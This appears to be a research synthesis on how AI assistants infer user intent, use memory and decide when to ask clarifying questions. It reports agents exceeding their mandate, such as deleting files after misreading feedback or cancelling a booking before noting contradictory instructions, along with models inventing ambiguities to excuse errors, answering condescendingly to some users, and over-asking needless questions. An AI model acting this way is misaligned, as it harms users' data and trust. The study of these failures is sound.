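An assistant with memory can use evidence from earlier sessions, but that evidence may no longer apply. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI research tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work. Much of the most useful work in his field then began to appear as preprints and company reports. The tool left these out for months, and he never saw an error because nothing looked wrong with the results it still returned.

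One remedy is to give older evidence less weight, as Hawkins and colleagues do in their model. Taking the square root of each likelihood for an old deletion halves its weight and lowers the posterior for "brief" from 0.77 to 0.55. This would not have helped Illingworth, because his rule was an explicit instruction and people reasonably expect those to last. An assistant could give its own inferences less weight as they age and occasionally remind users of the rules they wrote.

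What the assistant stores also matters. The note "Prefers brief emails" omits that the assistant was only 77% sure and was relying on a single message to a colleague. If it stored "deleted the greeting in an email to a colleague in March", it could reconsider what the deletion meant when the user next writes to a client. Storing everything may not work well either. Illingworth mentions an Anthropic report in which two models played a Pokémon game. One kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while the other kept nine and won four. The models may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

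Guesses based on who the user is are the least reliable evidence. If age and country predict how people read "professional" as poorly as they predicted how people read "likely", they should barely change the probabilities. By contrast, a single edit in the worked example raised the probability of the "brief" reading from 0.3 to 0.77.

### OpenAI's guidance on context and memory

The February 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) already allowed an assistant to infer from contextual cues, background knowledge and user history that its weakest defaults did not apply. For instance, a user who asks the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

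The October 2026 version has a new section, "Consider context carefully". As KIberblick describes it, the model should not use information about a user just because it is available. It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, that the model has misunderstood it, or that the wrong people will see the result. For example, if a user once told the model she was pregnant, a draft to her colleagues must not reveal it, even if the pregnancy would explain why she wants a gentle tone.

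OpenAI also wants the model to distinguish what a user said from what it has inferred, and not to treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. The model can still learn from a greeting the user deleted, but this guidance counts against saving "always writes brief emails" after seeing one brief email.

Inferred preferences may never override explicit instructions of the same or higher authority. If a user with a history of brief emails asks for a long one, the assistant should write a long one. The rule helps less when she asks for a "professional" email, because the instruction is explicit but its meaning isn't. An assistant that writes a brief email because of her history is interpreting her instruction. It would be overriding the instruction only if she meant something else, and it doesn't know whether she did.

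Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Yet he summarises the new section as saying that the model should, where possible, use what it knows about the user silently or naturally. These are compatible if the model keeps its inferences modest and explains them on request. According to KIberblick, users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation, and the model should answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

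### When "simple" is taken as "childish"

Suppose an engineer who moved countries last year writes, "Please explain me in simple way how works the pension of my company." The assistant notices the errors and writes about a magic piggy bank that grows while she sleeps, leaving out the employer's contribution and the tax rules.

"Simple" has at least three readings here. She may want plain words with all the content, fewer details, or an explanation fit for a child. Suppose these have prior probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The assistant misjudges the likelihoods. If it assumes that English errors like hers are eight times as likely from someone who wants an explanation for a child as from anyone else, the probability of that reading rises to 0.47, the highest of the three. But adults who are learning English make these errors too, and they have good reason to ask for plain words. Her errors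 are evidence about her English, not about how well she understands money. The topic is better evidence, since children rarely ask about company pensions.

The childish version may even be harder for her to read. Playful metaphors and idioms can confuse a learner who would have no trouble with "contribution" or "tax".

Ready-made categories make the mistake easier to make. The lowest reading level in Su and colleagues' system is "elementary level", which they define as text an elementary school student can easily understand. An assistant that offered only this and "PhD level" would have nothing suitable for an engineer who wants short sentences.

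Some research suggests that models draw unfair conclusions from how people write or who they seem to be. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Hofmann and colleagues gave language models matched texts in African American English and standard American English and asked about the writers. The models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara added short user biographies to factual questions. Models answered less accurately for users described as having less education or weaker English, and one model sometimes took a condescending tone. Neither study measured how often a model misreads a word such as "simple", and both tested models that are now old.

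A defender of inference can reply that ignoring group membership also causes misunderstandings. For example, patients would often misunderstand a doctor who spoke to them exactly as she speaks to colleagues. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want expectations to depend on a partner's social identity, and in their model evidence about the individual then corrects those expectations. This is a good defence of using a person's role in the conversation, because being a patient bears directly on which medical terms someone is likely to know, but it is a weaker defence of guessing from nationality or grammar. The correction also comes only after the first answer, and a user who feels insulted by that answer may leave before providing more evidence.

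The safest response is to treat the engineer's errors only as a sign that she may need simpler English. The assistant can use common words and short sentences, avoid idioms and keep all the content. If she wants fewer details, she can say so, but she can't ask about tax rules she doesn't know exist.

### Wrong inferences that nobody notices

When the assistant gives a poor answer, the user knows whether it asked her a clarifying question first, but she may never find out that it inferred something about her. An engineer who gets a very simple explanation of pensions, for example, might conclude that the assistant explains pensions badly, or that pensions really are that simple.

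A user's silence can make the assistant more confident in its reading. Suppose it starts with a 0.5 probability that a user means formal, then writes her five formal emails, and she edits none of them where the assistant can see. If 95% of users who mean formal would leave such an email alone, and 60% of the others would too, the probability that she means formal rises to 0.91. But about 8% of users who mean something else would also leave all five alone. On a large service that is a lot of people, and the assistant is now less likely to ask them what they mean.

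The assistant can limit the damage by treating an unedited draft as weak evidence and by telling the user which reading it inferred. OpenAI's requirement that a model explain its use of context helps only users who already suspect something, and only if the model can explain that use correctly. Illingworth recommends asking a tool to state in its own words what the user's rules are, but adds that this question would not have uncovered the line that caused his problem.

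Users can correct an inference more easily if it is in words. After each choice, Wojtowicz and colleagues showed participants what the model had inferred, such as that they love highly emotional films. Some participants could remove a statement, and others could change "love" to one of four weaker or opposite attitudes. Using these corrections improved the predictions further, and participants preferred the profiles the method produced. The method may work less well for writing. For films, wines and moral dilemmas, the dimensions captured 14% to 17% of the variation between options, but for answers written by language models they captured only 6%. Even if a user corrected every statement about her taste in emails, the statements might still miss most of the differences between emails.

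## Asking the user a clarifying question

A clarifying question is one the assistant asks before doing the work to find out what the user means, such as "Should the email to Dana be formal, or short and direct?" Writing a formal email and then offering to shorten it is not asking a clarifying question, because the assistant has already acted on one interpretation and the user can ignore the offer.

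A request for permission, such as "May I send it now?", differs from a clarifying question because the assistant knows what it would do and only needs the user's consent. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when AI agents should check with their users, makes the same distinction. An agent that asks which of two files named final_report.pdf the user means needs a fact, while an agent that asks whether it may delete a file permanently needs permission. Whenever an agent asked something during the test, Pochampally gave the same reply, "Yes, go ahead with that action," which would not answer a question like "Formal or brief?" Agents then acted after 97.5% of simple permission questions but only 65% of questions that offered an alternative.

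### Poor and good questions

Suppose the assistant responds to the request for a professional email with "What do you mean by professional?" The user now has to produce a definition, which she has probably never needed before. If she thinks the word is already clear, she may just reply "businesslike". A better question would be:

> Should this be formal ("Dear Ms Reyes"), short and to the point, or polished but friendly? If none of these is right, what bothers you about your draft?

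The user only has to recognise the interpretation she wants. The greeting shows her what the assistant means by "formal", which helps because people may understand that word differently too. The last sentence covers the possibility that she only wanted her typing errors fixed.

If a user asks for a "short" summary, the assistant's question should offer specific lengths, such as one paragraph or a full page. Asking whether the user wants it "quite short or very short" would still leave the length unclear.

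*SWE-Clar* (2026), which tests coding agents on projects with incomplete requirements, discourages vague questions. If an agent asks about the whole project at once, the simulated client has to ask it to choose a concrete decision to discuss. But offering more options doesn't always help. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) suggests asking a user who wants something "better" which of seven qualities she has in mind, including accuracy, persuasiveness and low running costs. The list is a good reminder of how many senses the word has, but the assistant should offer only the readings that make sense for the task. A user who is writing an email, for example, doesn't need to be asked about running costs.

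An assistant shouldn't ask about what it already knows. A prompt in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) tells a writing assistant not to focus on clarifying existing details. For example, if a user's draft gives Friday as the deadline, the assistant has no reason to ask about the deadline.

### Noticing, judging and wording

To ask a useful question, an assistant has to notice that people read the word differently, judge whether the answer would change the output enough to matter, and word the question so that the user can answer it. An assistant that assumes "professional" always means formal fails to notice the other readings. One that asks whether to open with "Hi" or "Hello" has noticed a real difference in taste but overestimated its importance. "What do you mean by professional?" is badly worded because it is hard for the user to answer.

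*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) divides clarification into deciding when to ask, deciding what to ask, and using the reply. Using the reply is a separate skill because a model can ask a good question and then fail to act on the answer. In the paper's translation tests, versions of the Llama 2 model chose the right translation less often after a clarification than they would have by guessing.

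How often an assistant asks clarifying questions is a poor measure of how well it judges when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) measures how often methods ask about vague instructions, and how often they correctly decide whether to ask when some instructions are vague and others are complete. An assistant that questioned every request would get a perfect score on the first measure. Methods that asked about equally often could differ a lot on the second.

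### Simulating the user's answers

Zhang and Choi also propose a method, Intent-Sim, for deciding when to ask:

1. The model writes a clarifying question. Given "There, on the trunk" to translate into French, it asked what type of trunk the user meant.
2. The model plays the user and answers the question ten times, with some randomness.
3. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
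4. The share of answers in each group serves as the probability *pᵢ* of that meaning. The method then calculates the entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

The entropy is zero if all ten answers agree. For the trunk, 60% of the answers described part of a car and 40% a storage chest, which gives 0.67. If the simulated users split 5–3–2 between formal, brief and warm readings of "professional", the entropy would be 1.03. If nine said formal and one said brief, it would be 0.33. The assistant asks about the requests with the highest entropy. When the readings fall into clearly separate groups, the Vendi score that Holter and colleagues use to count readings equals e^*H*, where *H* is the entropy, so a 5–3–2 split counts as about 2.8 readings.

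Zhang and Choi sample answers to a clarifying question rather than finished outputs, because outputs can vary for reasons the user can't help with. For example, a model that doesn't know a date may give a different one each time, even when the user's question is clear.

Intent-Sim's results were modest. When the researchers allowed questions about only 10% of inputs, it achieved between 6% and 24% of the improvement from clarifying every input, depending on the model and task. Choosing inputs at random would achieve 10%. The models tested, GPT-3 and Llama 2, are now very old, and newer ones may simulate users better.

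Two other weaknesses don't depend on the model's age. Entropy measures how divided the simulated users are, but not how much the difference matters to them. An even split between "Hi" and "Hello" has an entropy of 0.69, slightly more than in the trunk example, although hardly anyone would mind either greeting. The result also depends on the question the model writes in the first step. If the model asks who will receive the email, all ten simulated users may say Dana, and the method will miss the disagreement about "professional".

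### Separating unclear meaning from missing knowledge

*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) describes belief-augmented generation, in which a model answers a question ten times, then receives all ten answers in a new prompt and works out why they differ. If the answers mostly agree, the model should answer. If they address different interpretations, such as the football World Cup and the rugby one, it should ask which the user meant. If they contradict each other on the facts, it should say that it doesn't know.

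By default, the six models tested asked a question or declined to answer only 3% of the time. With two rounds of the method and the best prompt for each model, accuracy rose by 18.5 percentage points on average. This figure excludes questions a model declined to answer, and for some models declining produced most of the gain.

The models still had difficulty distinguishing ambiguous questions from ones they couldn't answer correctly. Of the questions they chose to clarify, 55–64% were ambiguous, compared with 52–55% of those they answered directly. Sometimes a model explained its own mistakes with an ambiguity that didn't exist. For example, after naming several actors for one role, it might ask which film adaptation the user meant when there was only one.

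An assistant writing a professional email rarely lacks facts, so this confusion should matter less. A more serious problem is that its ten drafts may all be formal even though users disagree about whether "professional" means formal. Intent-Sim has the same problem if the model always simulates a user who wants a formal email.

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) argues that ambiguity depends partly on what the model knows. "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has two correct answers: Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. The facts make the question ambiguous, but a model that knows only the 2016 film has just one answer to give.

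The CircleClar method requires a clarified version of a question to have exactly one answer, which must also be a correct answer to the original. Two versions with the same answer count as the same clarification. CircleClar uses these requirements to filter a model's answers. The model lists all the plausible answers, writes a clarified question for each, and then answers each clarified question several times. An answer stays on the list only if the model reliably gives it again. If no answers remain, the model should decline to answer. If one remains, it should give that answer, and if several remain, it should ask the user a clarifying question.

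This rule works less well for "professional". Tang and colleagues leave out purely linguistic ambiguity, and no clarification of the word would meet their first requirement, since thousands of different emails are formal. The advice to answer when the model has thought of only one possibility is also less convincing here. Asking doesn't help a user who means the 1967 film if the model has never heard of it, but a model that has thought only of formal emails can write a brief one once the user says she wants it.

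A developer could still use a round-trip check to decide which readings a clarifying question should offer. One model writes an email for each reading, and a second model matches the emails to the readings. If the second model can't distinguish the "polished" email from the "formal" one, the question shouldn't offer both.

### Models that recognise ambiguity but don't ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models that can recognise an ambiguous question also ask about it. They gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions from real Google searches. In one test the models had to judge whether each question was ambiguous, and in another they received only the question.

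When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When they were given only the question, 80–95% of their responses contained only an answer. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers.

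Some models may be worse at recognizing ambiguity than they appear, because a model that calls most questions ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones. Even so, the models judge questions ambiguous far more often than they ask for clarification. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old by now, but Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also usually tried to answer straight away.

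Su and Cardie also gave the models relevant Wikipedia passages. Accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55% on average, but the models asked even fewer questions. The passages didn't help the models recognise ambiguous questions, and seem to have acted mainly as a sign that an answer was available. Something similar could happen when a user attaches background material to a writing task. The third-quarter report would help an assistant get the figures in the email right, but it wouldn't show what she means by "professional".

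### The trade-off between assuming and asking

Dutta and colleagues measured how a whole conversation changes when a model asks more clarifying questions. They built a simulated user with a preference set, the smallest list of choices that determines what she wants. For a question about the performance of senior employees, the set might include how to measure performance, whether "senior" refers to age, role or joining date (a difference of sense), and where the cut-off lies (a difference of degree).

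The simulated user can reveal only the preferences in her set. If the model asks about one of them, she states it. If it asks about anything else, she tells it to use its best judgment. If it proposes an answer that violates a preference, she says which one. The conversation ends when an answer satisfies every preference, or after ten turns.

The researchers counted three signs that a user would be dissatisfied:

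- A wrong assumption is a preference that she had to state to correct the model, because it hadn't asked.
- A repeated question covers something that the model has already asked about or that she has already told it.
- An irrelevant question is about something outside her preference set.

Irrelevant questions count for less early on, when the model has more reason to explore. Each one counts as

1 / *I*^(1 − *r*/*n*),

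where *I* is the number of sensible interpretations, *n* is the number of preferences and *r* is how many of them are settled. With four interpretations and two preferences, an irrelevant question counts as 1/4 at the start, 1/2 once one preference is settled, and 1 when both are.

The table shows averages per conversation for GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA. A clean conversation has none of the three problems.

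| Instructions to the model | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Turns | Clean conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.90 | 31.8% |
| Ask when Intent-Sim finds high entropy | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 29.6% |
| Always clarify, never assume | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 4.20 | 24.6% |
| Optimized prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 2.10 | 39.5% |

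Telling the model to always ask for clarification cut wrong assumptions by about two thirds, but it also more than doubled the length of conversations and filled them with repeated questions. Final accuracy fell slightly, from 63.5% to 59.8%. Some of the repetition came from the model asking for finer distinctions on a point the user had already settled. For instance, after a user explained which sense of "why" she meant, the model kept asking about narrower versions of it. In other cases the model understood the user correctly but still asked for confirmation.

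To write the optimized prompt, the researchers had an AI coding tool review 600 conversations, half from models without instructions and half from models told always to clarify. The tool looked for recurring mistakes and revised the prompt to prevent them. It then did the same with the conversations in reverse order, and the researchers kept only the instructions that appeared both times. The result was eight rules:

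1. Ask only about genuine ambiguities, and not about anything with a clear conventional default.
2. Treat the user's answer as final.
3. Don't subdivide a point she has settled.
4. Don't silently assume the best-known interpretation.
5. Apply every constraint in the request.
6. Treat examples as illustrations, not as complete lists.
7. Follow well-established conventions without asking.
8. Put all the questions in one message.

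The prompt also raised the share of clean conversations from 36.0% to 44.8% on Ambrosia, a set of database queries, and from 19.9% to 32.0% on nvBench 2.0, a set of chart requests. It reduced wrong assumptions but led to slightly more unnecessary questions. About 60% of the AmbigQA conversations still had at least one problem.

Two features of the experiment make asking look more useful than it would be in practice. Every request was ambiguous, and the optimized prompt told the model so, so the results don't show how often it would ask needless questions about clear requests. The researchers also gave every interpretation of a request equal weight. In practice, most users may mean the same thing, in which case guessing without asking would be right more often than it was in the experiment.

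### From facts to adjectives

These benchmarks mostly test ambiguity about facts, databases and charts, where annotators can list the interpretations and look up the right answer for each. Annotators can't do this for an adjective such as "professional", because they can't list every interpretation or look up whether an email fits one.

Dutta and colleagues allow for requests with unlimited interpretations by putting only what the user cares about in her preference set. Anything she doesn't mention is up to the model. This seems right for the email to Dana, where a user may care about brevity but not about the exact wording. However, it makes their measure of irrelevant questions too lenient. If a request has 1,000 interpretations and one preference, an irrelevant question at the start counts as only 1/1,000, so the model could ask hundreds of them with little penalty. The researchers suggest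 counting only the most common interpretations, but someone would have to decide which those are.

A simulated user also always knows what she wants, whereas a real one may have no settled reading for a question to reveal.

The trade-off between assuming and asking probably applies here too, since it doesn't depend on the request being about facts. Repeated questions may be a bigger risk with adjectives, whose meanings can always be subdivided further. An assistant could ask a user who has chosen "warm" whether she means friendly, grateful or personal. The rule against subdividing a settled point therefore seems worth keeping. The rules about defaults are less helpful. An assistant won't ask if it sees formality as the clear conventional default for a professional email, but it will if it sees formality as only the best-known interpretation.

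Ambiguity is probably harder to notice in adjectives. A search for *The Jungle Book* turns up two films, but nothing in the draft to Dana shows that people read "professional" differently. Software engineers have more experience with this because they write requirements that many people must understand in the same way. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) counts a vague adjective in a requirement as ambiguous if people in the same field can reasonably interpret it differently. Its framework then generates an "elucidation question" to find the missing information. Asking about every such adjective makes sense for a document that a whole team will build from, but would be excessive for most emails.

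### "Clean up this folder"

Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up" a folder, and the agent is able to delete files. The folder contains 140 old installers and duplicates, 60 screenshots and 12 drafts of a report. She may want the files sorted into subfolders or the useless ones deleted. The agent is unsure what she means and what she has allowed it to do.

These two uncertainties need separate answers. Pochampally considers a similar instruction, to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. Moving a generated thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to follow that instruction, but deleting it permanently isn't.

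"Are you sure you want me to clean up this folder?" is a poor question here. A user who wants sorting and a user who wants deletion would both say yes. The agent should look through the folder first, which does no harm, and then ask something like:

> I can sort all 212 files into subfolders, or do that and also move the 140 installers and duplicates to the Trash, where you can restore them for 30 days. Which would you like? I won't delete anything permanently.

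Her choice settles both what she means and what the agent may do. She can also judge the options better because they mention actual files. Even sorting can break a program that relies on a file's old location, so the agent should record what it moves.

Current evidence suggests that many agents wouldn't ask about an ambiguous instruction. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks that differed in one detail, so that the agent should carry out one task but stop or ask about the other. When the detail made the requested action ambiguous, models handled both tasks correctly in only 19% to 53% of pairs. In a test with contradictory instructions for rebooking a flight, seven models pointed out the contradiction only after they had cancelled the existing booking.

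Agents may also be less careful when they act than when they give an opinion. All ten models in Pochampally's study asked the user less often when doing a task with tools than when judging a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate was 47.5% when judging and 4.2% when using tools. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but Su and Cardie found a similar pattern for factual questions.

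An agent can also misread the user's later feedback. If it sorts the files and the user replies that the folder is still a mess, the agent may take this as a request to delete things. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists a user's complaint that Claude had deleted files after repeatedly misreading ambiguous feedback as a request to delete them.

An earlier remark can also stop an agent from asking. In a scenario from *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent asks before it permanently deletes a to-do file, and the user replies, "Just handle it, don't ask." The agent then saves a note that she prefers decisive action without being asked for confirmation. If it relied on that note when cleaning up a folder, it might delete 140 files without asking, even though her remark was about a single file.

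Explicit rules can solve part of the problem. When Pochampally gave three models written rules about when to ask, their accuracy was at least 97%. A rule against permanently deleting files without permission would therefore probably keep the user from losing her report drafts. The agent would still have to find out whether she wanted the folder sorted or emptied.

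## How users respond to questions and to uncertainty

A clarifying question helps only if the user answers it correctly and still reads the result with some care. Most of the evidence comes from web search, shopping and planning, where the assistant lacks a fact or a concrete preference, and there is less evidence on subjective words.

### Whether people want to be asked

Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA*, ran an early preference test on 100 ambiguous factual questions. Their example of this ambiguity is a question about "young Tom Riddle", a character who appears at several ages in the *Harry Potter* films. For each question, three annotators compared listing the answers to every interpretation with asking which interpretation the user meant and then giving one answer. A majority preferred the clarifying question in 59% of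 cases and the list in 33%, and the other 8% had no majority. All three annotators preferred the clarifying question in 23 cases and the list in 5, none of which had more than three interpretations.

The annotators were judging other people's questions, so they weren't waiting for answers themselves. They also couldn't choose a single best guess with a note, which was the option that took the least effort in several of the worked examples above. The result also may not apply to writing tasks. Three versions of an email take longer to read than a list of three actors, which favours asking, but a user can judge a finished email more easily than a label such as "formal".

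*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a later comparison in which participants tried two prototypes for health questions. One answered immediately and then asked for more context, while the other spent the first four turns only asking questions. Eight of ten participants preferred to wait for the answer. The sample is small, and if all ten had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. People may also accept more questions about their symptoms than about the tone of an email, because they expect a doctor to ask.

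### Clarifying questions in web search

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, sometimes shows a clarifying question above its results, with up to five answers to click. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) analyses 74.6 million occasions when Bing did this. The paper reports click rates only relative to the average, so it shows which questions attract more answers but not what share of users answer.

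The wording of a question seemed to greatly affect whether users responded. They were much less likely to respond to "What would you like to know about…?" than to something specific such as "Who are you shopping for?". Click rates for different wordings differed by as much as 500%, and "What are you trying to do?" got far more clicks than "Which … do you mean?". Bing used these wordings after different searches, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, a user may find it easier to say whether the email to Dana is a friendly reminder or a final warning than which kind of "professional" she means. The number of answers offered made little difference.

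Bing's users also responded less to clarifying questions when their search words had several meanings. Zamani and colleagues call a search ambiguous if its words could refer to different things, and faceted if the topic is clear but has several aspects. The click rate was 0.70 times the average for ambiguous searches and 1.52 times the average for faceted ones. The researchers suspect that one meaning of an ambiguous search usually dominates and that the top results already cover it. If so, most users lose nothing by skipping the question, which supports having an assistant assume the meaning most people intend when a word has one very common meaning.

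Some questions got many clicks even though nearly everyone chose the same answer. When Bing asked which version of Windows a user wanted, "Windows 10" received over ten times as many clicks as the other versions. Zamani and colleagues suggest that these users had taken the version for granted and noticed the ambiguity only when they saw the question. This fits Marti and colleagues' finding that people overestimate how many others share their understanding of a word.

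Clicks on a clarifying question are a poor guide to whether it helps. According to *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, shorter and more ambiguous searches benefit significantly from clarification, but Bing's users clicked less on questions after those searches. They may have been skipping questions that would have helped them.

Zamani and colleagues found 16.6% less dissatisfaction in sessions where people used Bing's clarifying questions than in Bing searches overall. They counted users as dissatisfied if they quickly left a page they had clicked on or soon reworded their search. But users chose whether to use the questions, and Bing doesn't show one for every search, so the questions may not have caused the difference.

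Users also lose less by ignoring a question in search than in chat. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) notes that search users can skip the question and go straight to the results below it. If a chat assistant asks a question before writing an email, the user has to reply to get the email.

### The harm done by poor questions

In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues tested how the quality of clarifying questions affected 89 people looking for information on topics such as Bellevue, a city in Washington State. Some saw no clarifying questions, while others saw questions the researchers had written to be good, middling or poor. "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" was a good question. "What would you like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York?" was a poor one because it assumed the wrong Bellevue.

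| Questions shown | Average satisfaction (1–5) | Rated the system helpful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.33 | 25% |
| Poor ones only | 3.00 | 22% |
| Middling ones only | 3.63 | 50% |
| Good ones only | 3.65 | 72% |

The researchers gave no significance test for these ratings, and individual ratings varied by about a point either way, so the exact gaps are uncertain. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023), another search study, also found that good questions help and poor ones do harm, but it found that middling ones do harm too. A developer therefore can't assume that a middling question is better than none.

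A poor first question was hard to make up for. Satisfaction averaged 3.04 in sessions where a good question came at some point after a poor one, below the 3.33 average for sessions with no questions. If an assistant first asks about spelling conventions, the user may have lost patience by the time it asks about tone.

Participants clicked an answer to 26% of the poor questions, 66% of the middling ones and 63% of the good ones. A developer who measured only clicks could therefore remove the worst questions but would have no reason to improve the middling ones.

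### How many questions people will answer

*An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) measured people's patience with a shopping system. Each participant read a product description, which then disappeared. The system tried to find the product by asking whether various terms were relevant to it, and the participant could answer "Yes", "No" or "Not Sure". After every answer, the system showed pictures of the sixteen most likely products, and participants could stop whenever they liked.

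In one version, the system replaced participants' wrong answers with the correct ones. People answered a median of 7 questions per product and an average of 11.4. Most (77%) stopped because they had found the product, and 14% stopped because they were tired of answering. In the other version, the system used their answers as given. The median rose to 14 and the average to 21, while 34% stopped because they were tired of answering and 22% because the questions seemed irrelevant.

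These numbers are probably far higher than a user would tolerate before getting an email. The participants were paid specifically to answer questions, and they could see the system getting closer to the product. Tiredness became a common reason for stopping only when mistakes slowed the system down, which suggests that people's patience depends on visible progress. If an assistant asks three questions in a row and shows nothing in between, the user sees no progress.

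Users also give wrong answers. Between 12% and 17% of answers contradicted the product's description, even though participants had just read it. On average, they took about seven seconds per question.

Both figures affect the expected-loss calculation, in which a question took 30 seconds, counted as a loss of 3, and the user always answered correctly. At seven seconds, the loss would be 0.7. If 15% of answers were wrong and each led to a misreading with a loss of 10, asking would have an expected loss of 0.7 + 1.5 = 2.2, slightly less than the 2.5 for guessing with a note. The expected losses of a quick multiple-choice question and a note may therefore be closer than the invented figures implied. But the seven seconds don't include the time a user needs to get back into a conversation after leaving it to do something else.

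### Less checking after a question

A good question can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of 180 people, participants felt better understood after answering an assistant's questions, but they spent less time checking its work and accepted more of its mistakes.

The researchers wrote six everyday scenarios, including choosing earbuds, planning a trip to New York and renting an apartment. Each participant worked through three. Every scenario had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with an unstated preference. For example, one scenario involved buying a smart lock that had to be installed within a week, but left open whether the user would rather install it herself or pay someone.

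Half the participants received a response immediately. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, each with two options, and the response followed their choices. Their third preference was set at random, as were all three preferences in the group without questions. Each participant received three responses, one that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. In the lock scenario, a faulty response recommended installing the lock oneself, as the participant wanted, but mentioned that the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find each fault by comparing the response with the requirements, which stayed on the screen.

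| Measure | No questions | Two questions | Significant difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Responses for which people opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |
| All responses accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Faults that people named when asking for changes | 38% | 30% | No |
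| Faults that people later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% | No |
| Feeling that the assistant understood them (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |

Participants who had answered questions also reported less need to double-check, but they did not trust the assistant significantly more. Few of them found the questions a burden. The differences in naming and noticing faults were in the same direction as the other results, but in a study of this size they could be due to chance.

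The questions made people more likely to accept both correct responses (up 15 percentage points) and faulty ones (up 13), but did not clearly make people worse at telling the two apart. Part of the rise was justified because the responses suited people's preferences better, and requests for changes based on taste fell from 19% to 11%.

The harm from this therefore depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes. In the experiment, two thirds of the responses were faulty. If only 10 in 100 were faulty, the same changes would lead users to accept about 13 or 14 more correct responses, and one more faulty one, without further work. That trade-off is worthwhile for a dinner reservation but not for a bank transfer.

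#### Faults near the topic of a question

People who had answered questions accepted 60% of responses unchanged when the fault was in a part of the plan that a question had covered, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They also named the fault less often when a question had covered that part, in 23% of cases compared with 37%. The number of faults they later said they had noticed did not differ significantly.

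Zheng and colleagues explain this through grounding theory, which Clark and Brennan set out in 1991. In this theory, people in a conversation try to establish that they understand each other well enough for their current purpose, and a question, an answer and an acknowledgement give them evidence that they do. If an assistant asks who will install the lock and then recommends self-installation, as the user requested, she can reasonably conclude that it understood her. Zheng and colleagues suggest that she may also consider the whole topic of installation settled and stop checking the delivery date, which the exchange never covered.

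The higher ratings for being understood fit this account, as does the lack of any clear change in general trust. But the parts that the questions covered always followed the participant's own choice, while the remaining part followed a random one, so another possible explanation is that people look less closely at a paragraph that gives them what they want. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between the two explanations. An experiment could do so by giving some participants responses that suit them equally well without asking them anything, for instance by using preferences they had stated a week earlier.

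Some people let faults stand even though they had doubts. Participants who later said they had only suspected a problem kept the faulty paragraph 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). Even those who said they had noticed the specific fault kept it 24% of the time. Participants reported this after the researchers had explained the faults, so some may have overstated what they had seen.

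#### What this implies for subjective words

The experiment had no divergent terms. Its questions offered concrete alternatives, its faults broke explicit requirements, and the assistant never misunderstood an answer. With the email to Dana, the assistant might ask about tone, be told "formal" and write something much stiffer than the user meant. No list of requirements would reveal the mistake. The user might object sooner than the participants did, since she can feel that a tone is wrong without comparing two texts. Or she might accept the email because the assistant had asked and she had said "formal". The experiment can't show which is more likely.

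A user who has just settled the tone of an email may read the draft for tone and miss a mistake elsewhere, such as a request for the figures by Monday instead of Friday. Zheng and colleagues propose that assistants make extra checks on the parts of a response that their questions covered, because users are least likely to catch mistakes there.

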